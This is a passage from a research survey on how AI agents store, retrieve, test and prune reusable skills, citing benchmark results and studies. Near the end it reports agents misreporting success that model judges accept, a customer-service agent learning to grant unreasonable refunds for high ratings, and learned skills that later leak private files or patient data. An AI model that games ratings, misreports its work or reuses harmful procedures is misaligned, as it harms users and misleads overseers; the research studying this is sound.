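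One task was to speed up an online shop, whose checkout had to respond in under 800 milliseconds. The checkout fetched a user, the user's profile and some settings. With traces, the agent fetched the user and the settings together but waited for both before requesting the profile, and the checkout took 915 milliseconds. The skill file contained advice to start each request as soon as its inputs were ready. With the skill file, the agent requested the profile as soon as it had the user, and the checkout took about 712 milliseconds.

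According to a model's labels of the attempts, the agent ran out of time in 10.6% of cases with traces and 4.4% with skill files. Long records of old explorations may have distracted it. With skill files, however, the agent misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of cases.

The averages combine settings with very different results. On Terminal-Bench 2, OpenAI's Codex agent solved 75.5% of tasks with skill files from five successful runs and 44.5% with traces of those runs. On Terminal-Bench Pro, Google's Gemini agent did better with traces than with skill files for five of the six mixtures of successful and failed runs. Both agents scored below their baselines on all three benchmarks when given skill files from five failed runs.

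This experiment tests the effect of distillation, not of code. It also doesn't test whether skills can be reused on other tasks, because the agent reattempted the tasks the skills came from. A skill file can do well on its source task by recording details that would be useless elsewhere. The traces were also part of the agent's prompt, while the skill files were in its working environment for it to open when needed, which could explain some of the difference in timeouts.

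Xu and Wu (2026), in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, kept the content of expert-written skills as constant as they could and changed how the text presented it. They ran GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash on 30 tasks, five times per condition. Having a skill raised success by 27 to 36 points for GPT-5.5 and by 18 to 26 points for DeepSeek. Replacing general principles with a detailed checklist changed success by +0.7 and −6.7 points respectively, and adding a worked example changed it by +0.7 and +1.3. All four presentation effects could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to detect differences of one or two points, so it can't rule out effects as small as those between text and code. The results do suggest that a skill's content matters far more than its wording. Distillation may therefore help mainly by changing which information the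 agent receives.

### Why the results disagree

The following table shows what differed in each comparison. The last column gives the higher-scoring version and its lead in percentage points of task success, or of step accuracy for Mind2Web.

| Comparison | Tested before storage | Format | Skill size | Use | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all WebArena tasks | Programs only | Text or code | Different | Text read, code called | Code, 4.1 |
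| Wang and colleagues, tested skills on the shop | Both | Text or code | Same | Text read, code called | Code, 1.1 |
| Wang, Mao and colleagues, workflows in memory | Neither | Text or code | Same | Both read | Text, 0.3 |
| Feng and colleagues, whole-task skills | Neither | Text or code | Same | Text read, code read or called | Text, 2.9 |
| Feng and colleagues, subtask skills | Neither | Text or code | Similar | Text read, code read or called | Text, 1.4 |
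| Jiang, Huang and colleagues, traces and skill files | Neither | Both text | Skill files condensed | Both read | Skill files, 6.1 |

Code does better than text in the two rows where it was tested and worse in the three where it wasn't. This fits the arithmetic of decisions, in which an unreliable function is worse than having no function. The difference in testing also explains much of the apparent conflict between the early and late results, since Wang and colleagues compared short, tested functions with untested text, while Feng and colleagues compared untested functions with untested text.

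Testing isn't the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues found in their experiments that Agent Skill Induction's tested functions still did worse than text workflows, and they attributed this to missing branches. Rerunning the original task can't reveal a missing branch if that task never needed it.

The environments also differ in how many decisions a function can save. On WebArena, the agent decides on each click separately, so a function that makes four clicks saves three decisions. In AppWorld, the agent already acts by writing Python and can put several operations into one step. It can read a text skill and write code adapted to the current task. A stored function therefore saves fewer decisions there, but it is still less flexible than a text skill.

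Skill size has the most consistent effect within a single study. In Feng and colleagues' averages, moving from whole-task to subtask skills turned a loss into a gain for both formats, a change of 3.1 points for text and 4.6 for code. Format alone seems to matter little when the agent only reads the skill, except when the agent tries to call code it can't run.

The separate effect of calling skills as functions is the least certain. With tested skills of the same size, calling them led to two more completed tasks on the shopping site, where attempts are short and calling saves few decisions. The advantage should be larger on long, repetitive tasks, but Wang and colleagues compared callable functions only with ordinary text workflows on those tasks. Giving an agent the tested skills as text on the same tasks would show how much of the 21-point lead comes from calling.

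## How often stored skills are reused and when they pay

The last section compared how many tasks agents solved with stored skills, but success rates don't show how often agents reused those skills. An agent that stores a function and never calls it again has written, tested and listed it without saving any work on later tasks.

### Counting reuse

*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) counts a skill as reused N times if it appears in N + 1 solutions, since the first appearance is not reuse. For example, an agent might have a function for searching reviews that helps it with three tasks: counting the reviews that contain "satisfied", then those that contain "disappointed", then those that contain "refund". The function appears in three solutions, so the agent has reused it twice.

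Higher accuracy doesn't prove that a system reuses its stored skills. Accuracy also depends on the model, so a system can do well with a useless library or badly with an excellent one. Systems that build libraries also tend to make more model calls than their baselines, and the extra attempts alone can raise accuracy. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations measured accuracy, the complexity of the stored functions or how easily people could check the solutions, but not how often the functions were reused. They counted reuse in two mathematics systems whose developers had reported higher accuracy.

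The first system, LEGO-Prover, turns proofs written in English into formal proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks every step. Its library contains lemmas, small proved results that a longer proof can use. One set of model calls, the prover, attempts each problem up to 100 times with lemmas from the library in its prompt. Another set, the evolver, proves lemmas the prover has requested and rewrites old ones to make them more useful.

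LEGO-Prover learned over 20,000 lemmas in its four published runs. About 6% of them (1,233) were in the prover's prompt when it solved a problem. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. Matching only the lemmas' names, in case the prover had edited the rest, gives six names that appeared in two solutions and none in three.

The lemmas could still have helped in ways that don't appear in these logs, for example as patterns to imitate. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each problem its own library, so nothing could pass between problems. This version solved one fewer problem than the original. The test was small, with 12 problems, 50 attempts at each and two trials, and a library built from 12 problems contains little that other problems could reuse.

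The second system, TroVE, writes Python functions to answer questions from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. It generates 15 programs for each question and returns the most common answer. Five of the programs use a function from the library, five write a new helper function, and five ignore the library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran TroVE and found that it had learned only 15 functions. Across 3,201 questions, three correct solutions reused a learned function, two using `is_prime` and one using `is_perfect_square`.

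They then replaced the programs that used the library with more of the other two kinds, keeping the total at 15. This version scored higher than the original on three of the four subjects they tested, and the difference was statistically significant on two of them. In number theory, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. The original did slightly better only in geometry, where its library contained no functions, just statements that import standard Python packages.

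Berlot-Attwell and colleagues attribute the reported gains to two other mechanisms. LEGO-Prover queues lemmas that failed Isabelle's check for the evolver to retry, so the system is correcting its own mistakes on the current problem. TroVE takes a majority vote over 15 programs, and voting over repeated samples improves accuracy with or without a library.

They also note that the MATH questions are so varied, and Python's standard packages already cover so much of what the questions have in common, that there may be almost nothing left to learn. In that case, the counts reflect the dataset as much as the systems. WebArena is different because many of its tasks share a template.

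### The same budget for both sides

A follow-up paper, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), reran LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. The prover did use the lemmas it received. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 successful proofs contained a lemma from the prompt word for word, and 47 contained a lemma's name. But with all three models, no lemma appeared word for word in the proofs of two different problems.

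The follow-up also looked for lemmas that the model had adapted. It scored each lemma by the share of its words that someone would have to delete or replace to match it to part of the proof. The lemmas in the prompt resembled the proof more closely than other lemmas LEGO-Prover had written. This difference disappeared when a lemma had to resemble the proofs of two problems. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues conclude that the lemmas are too specific to help beyond the problem that led LEGO-Prover to write them.

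They then compared LEGO-Prover's cost with that of Draft-Sketch-Prove, a baseline that converts the English proof to Isabelle directly and keeps no library. A LEGO-Prover attempt costs about six times as much with the two GPT-4o models and 14 times as much with o3-mini, because the evolver runs alongside the prover and the prover works in two stages. The table gives the percentage of problems each system solved with the same number of attempts and with the same budget, which allowed LEGO-Prover fewer attempts.

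| Model | Share of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same attempts | LEGO-Prover, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With the two stronger models, LEGO-Prover beats the baseline when both get the same number of attempts, but only matches it or falls behind when both get the same budget. The samples are small, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones might make better use of a library. The objection about budgets also applies to web agents, because judging an attempt, writing functions and rerunning the task all take model calls that an agent without skills could use for a second try.

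### When storing a skill pays

DreamCoder, the library-learning system from the first section, keeps a function only if reusing it saves more space than storing it takes. In simplified form, its rule is to choose the library L that minimizes

- size(L) + Σ size(x, L)

where size(x, L) is the length of the shortest solution to problem x that can be written with the library, and the sum runs over all the problems.

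Suppose storing a function takes 5 units of work, and calling it takes 2 units and replaces four steps that take 1 unit each. Each use then saves 2 units, so the net saving after k uses is 2k − 5. This is −3 after one use, −1 after two and 1 after three, so storing the function saves work overall from the third use onward.

Under these assumptions, a skill must be used three times, or reused twice, to be worth storing. None of LEGO-Prover's lemmas would have met that threshold, and `is_prime` is the only one of TroVE's functions that would have. The actual threshold depends on the length of each lemma or function, but storing a skill that appears in only one solution is almost never worthwhile.

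An agent that learns as it goes needs slightly more reuse to benefit. The formula assumes every solution uses the new function, including the one the function came from. The agent has already completed that first task without the function, so it needs three later tasks. If rerunning the task to test the function takes another 5 units, the agent breaks even at the fifth later use and gains from the sixth.

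The rule measures length, not whether the code works. A short function that fails on one call in five could compress the solutions well and still lower the success rate, as the arithmetic in the last section showed. The rule also undervalues a skill that is rarely needed but lets an agent complete a task it would otherwise fail. Even a single reuse may justify storing such a skill.

### The utility problem

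The compression rule charges for storage once, but an agent pays for its library every time it looks through it. Steven Minton described this difficulty in 1988 in his work on PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules to guide its search. The planner had to check whether each rule applied at each decision, including the many decisions where it didn't. With enough rules, the checking could take longer than the search it was meant to shorten. Researchers call this the utility problem. Minton estimated a rule's value as

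- utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of checking it

A rule that saves 100 milliseconds at one decision in 50, and takes 3 milliseconds to check at every decision, has a utility of 100 × 0.02 − 3 = −1. The rule is correct and saves time when it applies, but checking it makes the planner slower overall. PRODIGY discarded rules whose estimated utility was negative.

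Checking for a stored skill has several drawbacks for a language-model agent. The names and descriptions of skills take up space in the context window on every task, searching the library takes model calls, and the agent may pick the wrong skill. Guo and colleagues' household agent picked the wrong skill when its library was full of overlapping functions.

### Finding the right skill in a large library

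Most experiments on this question use the tasks in *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 87 tasks comes with an automatic test of the result and one or more skill packages written by people, called curated packages. Because the benchmark records which packages belong to which task, researchers can mix them with others and see whether an agent finds the right ones.

Jiang and colleagues mixed each task's own skill packages into pools of 5 to 100. They gave two agents, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Codex with GPT-5.4, access to the whole pool and recorded which packages the agents opened. As the pools grew, the share of opened packages that belonged to the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, averaged over the two agents. Task success stayed about the same, at 36.4% with the smallest pools and 39.3% with the largest.

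In pools of 100, the agents still opened between 54% and 74% of the packages that belonged to the task, but they also opened many others. Opening an irrelevant package apparently wastes tokens more often than it makes the task fail, and a related package can sometimes work in place of the intended one.

In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues had a program rank the packages by how similar their descriptions were to the task, without running anything. Having similar packages in the pool lowered accuracy more than having a larger pool did. When the other packages were chosen at random, the top-ranked package was a correct one 97.7% of the time in pools of 5 and 84.1% in pools of 100. When the others covered similar subjects, the figures were 70.5% and 53.4%. A library that an agent fills with its own skills from one website is likely to resemble the pools of similar packages.

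In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents search 34,198 public packages. They tested the agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks, with three runs each, and made the conditions harder in steps. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Packages available to the agent | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Curated packages, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4 |
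| Curated packages, which the agent may load or ignore | 51.2 |
| Curated packages plus distracting ones, five in total | 43.5 |
| Five that the agent found in the collection, curated ones included in it | 40.1 |
| Five that the agent found in the collection, curated ones removed from it | 38.4 |
| None | 35.4 |

Claude lost 12 points before it had to search for packages. It loaded all the curated packages in only 49% of runs when no others were available, and in 31% when other packages were present as distractions. It lost more when it had to search. With the best search method, the agent wrote several queries and inspected the results, and the top five contained 65.5% of the curated packages on average. A single search with the task description found 47.0%.

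The last step matters most for reuse because it is the only one in which nobody had prepared packages for the tasks. Claude's remaining gain was 3 points. Kimi K2.5 scored 2.0 points lower with retrieved packages than with none, and Qwen3.5 scored 0.8 points lower. On 84 tasks, differences this small may all be due to chance, so the safest reading is that packages from a general public collection made almost no difference on these tasks.

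Distractions lowered Claude's score by almost 8 points in Liu and colleagues' experiment, while larger pools did not lower scores in Jiang and colleagues'. These results may be compatible, because even the smallest pools in Jiang and colleagues' experiment contained distracting packages. The damage may come from having to choose at all, and going from a few wrong options to many may add little.

Liu and colleagues recovered some of the loss by letting the agent study the retrieved packages and rewrite them for the current task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks without curated packages, retrieval and rewriting together raised Claude's success rate from 57.7% to 65.5%. On SkillsBench, rewriting worked well only when the retrieved packages were already fairly relevant. Rewriting a package for each task also takes up some of the work that reuse was meant to save.

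Even a relevant package can be the wrong choice. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, define a skill's utility as the change in an agent's success rate on the same tasks when it has the skill. They ran the SkillsBench packages with three models in each of three agent programs. On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same packages helped some of the nine combinations and hurt others. Some of this variation must be noise, because even a package with no effect would seem to help in some of the nine comparisons and hurt in others. Some of it also seems to have a real cause, because in the recorded attempts some agents struggled to carry out the procedure a package recommended.

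They also compared published alternatives for the 23 tasks that need a single package. In 23% of cases, the candidate ranked most relevant did worse than a lower-ranked one. Ranking candidates by whether they covered the operations the task required raised the top candidate's success rate by 4 to 6 percentage points. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because the gain amounts to one task in 23 or slightly more.

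### Packages written by people and by models

The curated packages improved the success rate of all 18 combinations of model and agent program that Li and colleagues tested. The average rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and gains for individual combinations ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points. By field, gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), probably because models already know more about the last two from training.

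Tasks with the most guidance gained the least. Tasks with up to three packages gained 18 to 19 points, and those with four or more gained 10.1. Compact or standard-length packages brought gains of about 20 points, while the most exhaustive ones brought 0.7. The utility problem predicts this pattern, but the comparison is between different tasks, and those with long documentation may be harder.

These gains are close to a best case. Liu and colleagues object that some curated packages nearly state the solution. For a task about identifying flood days at river gauges, the three packages explain how to download the water levels, give the address of the flood thresholds and supply code for counting the days. Li and colleagues required contributors to write packages for a class of problems, and an automatic check rejected any that contained a task's file names, specific numbers or expected outputs.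 The flood packages can satisfy that rule and still fit one task far better than anything a user would normally have. The benchmark's packages also averaged 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for public packages in general.

On three of the 18 combinations, Li and colleagues also tried packages that the agent had written for itself. The table gives the success rate without packages as a percentage and the changes in percentage points.

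| Agent | No packages | Curated | Self-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | +24.8 | −11.5 |

Agents may still be able to write useful skills, because the experiment doesn't test what Agent Skill Induction or Agent Workflow Memory do. The agent wrote its packages in a separate session before anyone had attempted the task. It could read the instruction and look around the environment, but its prompt included the order "Do not solve the task directly." A fresh copy of the agent then received the packages and nothing else from that session. The packages therefore recorded what the model expected to work, without evidence from any attempt.

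Li and colleagues reviewed the attempts and found three causes for the losses. Sometimes the second agent never found the packages, and sometimes writing them replaced work on the task. Some packages also contained incorrect instructions stated as fact, which is to be expected when nobody has tested them.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, add that an agent in this condition writes its packages for a task it has already seen and uses them at once, so the results don't show whether it could build a library for later. In their benchmark, SkillGenBench, models write skills from code repositories and long documents for 187 tasks. With skills from five generation methods, each averaged over six models, success rates on the repository tasks ranged from 10.8% to 14.4%, compared with 13.8% without skills. On the document tasks, they ranged from 21.4%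 to 25.0%, compared with 23.4% without skills. Useful skills for these tasks do exist, because the researchers kept only tasks that an agent could solve with a reference skill. They had refined that skill repeatedly using the task's tests, which were not available to the five methods.

Skills written after successful attempts do much better, at least on the tasks they came from. On selected SkillsBench tasks, Jiang and colleagues gave agents skill files based on five successful runs. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 50.8% to 72.5%, and Gemini CLI rose from 47.6% to 74.3%.

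### Skills improved by trial and error

In a comparison from October 2026, skills that a model had written, tested and revised beat the curated ones on this benchmark. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent that starts with a nearly empty skill file, watches other agents attempt the task with it, and works out from the record why they failed. This agent then proposes one or two revised versions and tests them. A separate reviewer, which can't see the first agent's reasoning, rejects revisions that make no substantive change or that no agent opens. The search ends after four revisions, or earlier if the first agent finds nothing left to fix.

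The instructions for this procedure are also stored in a skill file. The agent improves that file in the same way, scoring each version by how much the resulting task skills improve. The table gives success rates on 83 SkillsBench tasks with Codex and GPT-6 Luna.

| Skills | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Self-written before any attempt | 42.9 |
| Curated | 56.4 |
| Improved by trial, original procedure | 55.9 |
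| Improved by trial, self-improved procedure | 60.7 |

The improved skills beat the curated skills by 4.3 percentage points, or between three and four tasks. The lead was similar with another model (66.5% against 61.2%) and with another agent program (56.9% against 53.3%), so luck is unlikely to explain it. The improved skills did far better in mathematics (92% against 40% on five tasks) but worse in cybersecurity, natural science and finance.

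The result shows that feedback from attempts can make up for missing human expertise if it comes from a reliable automatic test. It is weak evidence about reuse, because Tao and colleagues developed a separate skill for each benchmark task. A skill tuned to one problem has some advantage over a curated package written for a class of problems.

Later use of a skill also has to save enough tokens to make up for those spent improving it. Improving one skill took 8.7 million input tokens and 66,000 output tokens on average, and improving the procedure itself took about as many as improving eleven skills. A company that runs the same report every day might save that many tokens quickly, but for a task that comes up twice a year, the agent would probably use fewer tokens overall without a skill.

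### Removing skills that don't help

If every stored skill has a running cost, an agent should also delete some. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, describe a system that keeps a usefulness score u for each text skill and updates it after each batch of tasks:

- u ← 0.6 · u + 0.4 · r

Here r is the average reward on the tasks in the batch where the system retrieved the skill. The system ranks skills by a weighted sum of their relevance to the task (40%) and their usefulness score (60%) and gives the agent the top three. Skills also gain or lose votes when a model reviews the attempts. If a skill's score drops below a threshold or its votes become negative, the system moves it to a "graveyard", where it can't be retrieved, and no new skill may take its name. The library holds at most 30 skills, and the system tests each set of changes on separate tasks before accepting it.

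On SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 56.5% with the full system and 50.4% without the graveyard. Removing the step that tests changes before they are stored lowered the score further, to 42.5%. Testing before storage seems to matter more than cleaning up afterwards, at least on this benchmark.

In one run with a small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the library began with five skills and an accuracy of 17.5% on the trial tasks. Simply adding five more skills did not change the accuracy. In the next round the system added two skills and voted down four, and accuracy rose to 30.0%. Pruning may not account for all of that gain, since the two new skills may also have helped.

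The usefulness score records how well tasks went when the agent had the skill but, unlike Minton's formula and Cheng and colleagues' definition, doesn't compare this with how they would have gone without it. Suppose a skill for merging damaged spreadsheets raises success on those tasks from 10% to 30%, while a note to save the file has no effect on easy tasks that the agent already solves 90% of the time. The merging skill's score will settle near 0.3 and the note's near 0.9. The system would then favor the useless note in retrieval and, with a high enough threshold, send the useful skill to the graveyard. Measuring the difference a skill makes would require running some tasks without it, which takes more attempts.

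## What testing a skill does and does not show

Most systems add a skill to their library after only a few tests. Agent Skill Induction reruns the original task once, Voyager stores a function after one approved run, and LATM requires correct answers to three new problems. Passing these tests is weaker evidence than it seems, and a skill that passes can still do harm later.

### How much a clean record proves

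Suppose a skill fails on a fraction f of the tasks an agent might use it for, and each test is a random draw from those tasks. The chance that the skill passes n tests in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f at which this chance drops to 5%:

- (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tests passed without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
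| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single success therefore rules out very little. In the earlier example of a 20-decision task, a function had to work on about 86% of calls to be worth having. To show this with 95% confidence, the function must pass 20 tests without a failure.

Most skills that have passed only one test may still be good, because the share of bad skills in a library also depends on how good the candidates were. Suppose a system writes 100 functions, of which 50 always work and 50 fail on half of all tasks. If the library keeps only those that pass one test, it will contain the 50 good functions and about 25 faulty ones, so a third of it will be faulty. If each function must pass three tests, only about 6 faulty functions will remain, or 11% of the library.

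The calculation is also valid only if the tests resemble later use. Thirty reruns of the reviews task with the word "satisfied" could expose a function that sometimes clicks before the page has loaded, but they would not reveal missing branches or the effects of later changes to the site.

### When the judge is wrong

On most websites, the agent also needs a model judge to decide whether a test succeeded. Suppose 40 of an agent's 100 attempts succeed, and the judge accepts 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures. It approves 36 successes and 12 failures, so it is right about 84 of the 100 attempts, but a quarter of its approvals are wrong. On harder tasks, where only 10 of 100 attempts succeed, the same judge would approve 9 successes and 18 failures, so two thirds of its approvals would be wrong.

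How much a second test with the same judge helps depends on whether the judge repeats its errors. Suppose the agent turns the 48 approved attempts into skills and reruns the tasks, and the 36 good skills work again while the 12 bad ones fail. If the judge's errors on the two tests are independent, it approves about 32 good skills and 2 or 3 bad ones, and the share of wrong approvals drops from 25% to 7%. If it misreads the same page in the same way, it approves all 12 bad skills again.

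Measured error rates are close to those in the example. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares judges with the expert verdicts from AgentRewardBench. Judges that write out their answer, as ordinary language models do, had a precision of 77% to 89%, meaning that 11% to 23% of their approvals were wrong. They recognized 35% to 65% of the real successes. Kev-4B, a small model that returns a probability of success, recognized 88.0% of them, but its precision was 65.3%.

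The agent's final message is one source of false approvals. *An Illusion of Progress?* reports that agents often claim results they didn't achieve, and that judges believe them. A judge that reads only this message can also miss faults. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), the experimenters inserted faults into correct runs, and most of these faults left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault. It flagged the clean versions just as often, so its flags didn't distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

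### A pass that belongs to the whole library

Some systems test the library as a whole and keep a new skill if the average score rises. *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines one such decision in an agent whose skills manage its memory of long conversations. The system had accepted a new skill because the score rose by 0.006. The standard error of each score was about 0.004, so the rise could easily have been noise.

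Each skill's contribution was measured by removing only that skill and comparing the results on the same 314 questions. The new skill contributed −0.005, too small to distinguish from zero. An older skill called `insert` contributed +0.084, far more than any other. Its contribution depended on which other skills were available, falling to +0.018 when one of them was missing. On a different set of questions, `insert` contributed −0.035, although this reversal could be due to chance.

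Even a perfectly accurate score for the whole library can't show that every skill helps. If a new skill adds five solved tasks, the total rises by five whether an older skill helps the agent solve three tasks or makes it fail three it would otherwise solve. Identifying the harmful skill requires running the agent many times without it. With 314 questions, Zhao and colleagues could measure one skill's contribution only to within about 0.04, which is several times the score differences the system used to accept or reject skills.

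### Counting what a skill breaks

A skill can fix some tasks and spoil others that the agent used to solve. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGen*, count both. Their system first runs the agent without any skill on two sets of tasks. In the first set, it pairs failed attempts with similar successful ones, looks for steps that the failures left out, and writes a text skill, sometimes with scripts. It then runs the agent with this skill on the second set. A repair is a task that the agent solves only with the skill, and a regression is one that it solves only without it. With m tasks in the second set,

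- net effect = (repairs − regressions) / m

The system revises the skill over several rounds and selects the version with the largest net effect. It discards even that version unless the repairs exceed the regressions by a set minimum of at least one task.

Ma and colleagues then tested the results on new tasks, using eight models and ten benchmark settings. Success rates rose in 50 of the 80 combinations, stayed the same in 25 and fell in 5, by at most 5 points. Each model's average gain was between 3.3 and 10.1 points. This is better evidence than a single successful rerun, because the agent attempted the same new tasks with and without the skill.

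Another result shows why a system shouldn't simply keep the latest revision. By the eighth round, the latest version lowered success by 3.1 points on average, while the best version so far raised it by 8.1. The 8.1-point gain is probably too high, because the system chose the best version using the same tasks that produced the score, and the highest of eight noisy scores is partly luck.

Two skills with the same net effect can also differ in ways that matter to a user. Suppose a system tests two skills on 100 tasks each. One repairs 12 tasks and breaks 2, and the other repairs 30 and breaks 20. Both have a net effect of 10 points, so SkillGen's rule treats them alike. If neither skill had any effect, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 30 to 20 about 20% of the time. The second skill may therefore be useless, and it makes the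 agent less predictable.

### Testing again before a skill covers more

A skill's description can cover more cases than its tests did. *SkillCommit* (He and Yang, 2026) addresses this by requiring new tests whenever a skill's scope grows. Its skills are written guidance for reasoning problems with known answers, such as whether two consecutive signings comply with the NBA's salary rules.

The process has three stages:

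1. When the agent fails a problem, a model that can see the correct answer writes a short correction, called a patch. The agent tries the problem again with the patch but without the answer. The model gets three tries, and in 88.0% of cases one of its patches works.
2. The system looks for older skills with similar wording and tests them crosswise. The agent attempts the new problem with the old skill, and the old skill's problems with the new patch. If enough of these attempts succeed, a model checks whether the patch and the skill rely on the same mechanism.
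3. If they do, a model writes a more general skill to cover both. The agent must then solve every problem in the proposed scope with it.

For example, if an old skill covers three problems, the second stage involves four attempts. If the old skill solves the new problem and the patch solves two of the three old ones, the compatibility score is 3/4. Patches that don't match any existing skill can be combined into a new skill in a similar way.

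If the general skill solves only some of the problems, the system can restrict it to those and test it again. Otherwise, it keeps the old skill and stores the patch separately. In one run on legal exemptions, a skill went from covering two source problems to covering five. Three attempts to extend it to a sixth failed the replay, so the system kept the five-problem version.

The table shows DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results when He and Yang removed each check. The NBA column gives the percentage of correct answers, and the legal column gives macro-F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed and false answers across categories.

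| Version | NBA rules | Legal exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.1 | 96.0 |
| Without testing and revising patches | 53.3 | 91.4 |
| Without the compatibility checks | 42.2 | 88.9 |
| Without the final replay | 48.9 | 89.1 |
| No skills | 28.9 | 86.3 |

Every check seems to help, and skipping the compatibility checks hurts the most. But the test used only 45 NBA problems, and He and Yang don't report how much the results vary between runs. On a set of 100 problems about airline rules, their method, SkillCommit, and an older one, ExpeL, each repaired 24 failures. ExpeL also made the agent fail 8 problems that it had solved without help, while SkillCommit caused no such failures.

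The final replay still tests the skill on old problems. If the five problems were a random sample, passing them all would still leave an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate. They aren't a random sample, because the model may revise the skill until it passes. He and Yang acknowledge that replay doesn't guarantee a skill works on every input in its stated scope. Their method also needs a reliable way to check answers, which an agent on a live website rarely has.

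### Keeping the evidence for each edit

When a revision changes several lines of a skill at once, a single score doesn't show which lines helped. In *EviSkill*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested edits from an existing method by rerunning the tasks that had prompted them. Some edits improved the result, while others changed nothing or made it worse. Some revisions that failed as a whole still contained useful edits.

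Their system therefore links each edit to a "Replayable Evidence Card", which records the proposed correction and the exact trajectory steps that support it. To test an edit, the system repeats the old attempt up to where the problem began, then lets the agent continue with the edited skill. A model compares the old and new segments, then accepts the edit, rejects it, or sends it back for one more revision.

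The system combines accepted edits into one revision, which has to score higher than the current skill on a separate set of tasks. If it doesn't, the system replays each edit individually and puts those that still work on a provisional list. The agent practises with them in the next round, but the official skill stays unchanged.

These links would make it much easier to trace a bad instruction to its source. But the test has familiar weaknesses. A model judges the replay, and the combined revision has to score only slightly higher, so it could pass by luck. Replay also requires returning the environment to an earlier state. That is easy in a simulation but often impossible on a live site, where the agent may already have sent a message or made a payment.

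### Success at the wrong thing

All these tests measure whether the agent completes its task, but an agent can complete a task in a way that nobody should repeat. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines misevolution as learning from experience that leads an agent to unintended or harmful behavior. In one simulation, a customer-service agent remembered past conversations and customers' ratings. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Its rate of unsafe answers then jumped because it had correctly learned that refunds earn good ratings, which were its measure of success.

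They also studied stored programs. In each of 25 cases, the agent first did a harmless task for which it might write a tool, and then a similar task where using that tool carelessly could cause a security problem. Averaged over eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The tool was faulty in 34.5% of cases. In the other 31.0%, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new situation required. Testing the tool alone could catch only the failures caused by a faulty tool.

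In one example, a tool deleted names and phone numbers from customer records, which was enough for its first job. The agent later used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. These cases don't show how much of the danger comes from storing tools, since the same models might also write insecure code from scratch.

### From an unsafe success to a later harm

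Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, provide the missing comparison. They follow unsafe procedures from the task where an agent learns them to later, harmless tasks. For a library L and a task q, they define:

- Auth(L) = 1 if L contains at least one unsafe skill, meaning a skill whose procedure can itself cause harm
- Ret(q, L) = 1 if the agent retrieves an unsafe skill for q
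- Harm(q, L) = 1 if the agent completes a harmful objective while doing q

One paper counts a case as skill misevolution when the final library is unsafe, the agent retrieves an unsafe skill for a harmless task, and the agent does more harm on that task than it would with the original library. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to create an automatic step that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save it as the standard setup. Much later, someone asks for the standard setup, and the agent sends the files again.

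Each trial has 21 tasks in blocks of three. Three blocks contain malicious requests and alternate with three blocks of related harmless work. After each of these six blocks, the agent may update its skills. The last block is a new session of harmless tasks, and only the skill library carries over. A control agent does the same 21 tasks but never updates its library. There were 25 trials for each of 21 combinations of agent program and learning method, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7.

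All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. The table shows, for two of the agent programs, the percentage of the 75 new-session tasks in which each caused harm.

| Learning method | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| EvoSkill | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| SkillClaw | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| AutoSkill | 16.0 | 14.7 |
| SkillsVote | 18.7 | 2.7 |
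| SkillOpt | 0.0 | 0.0 |

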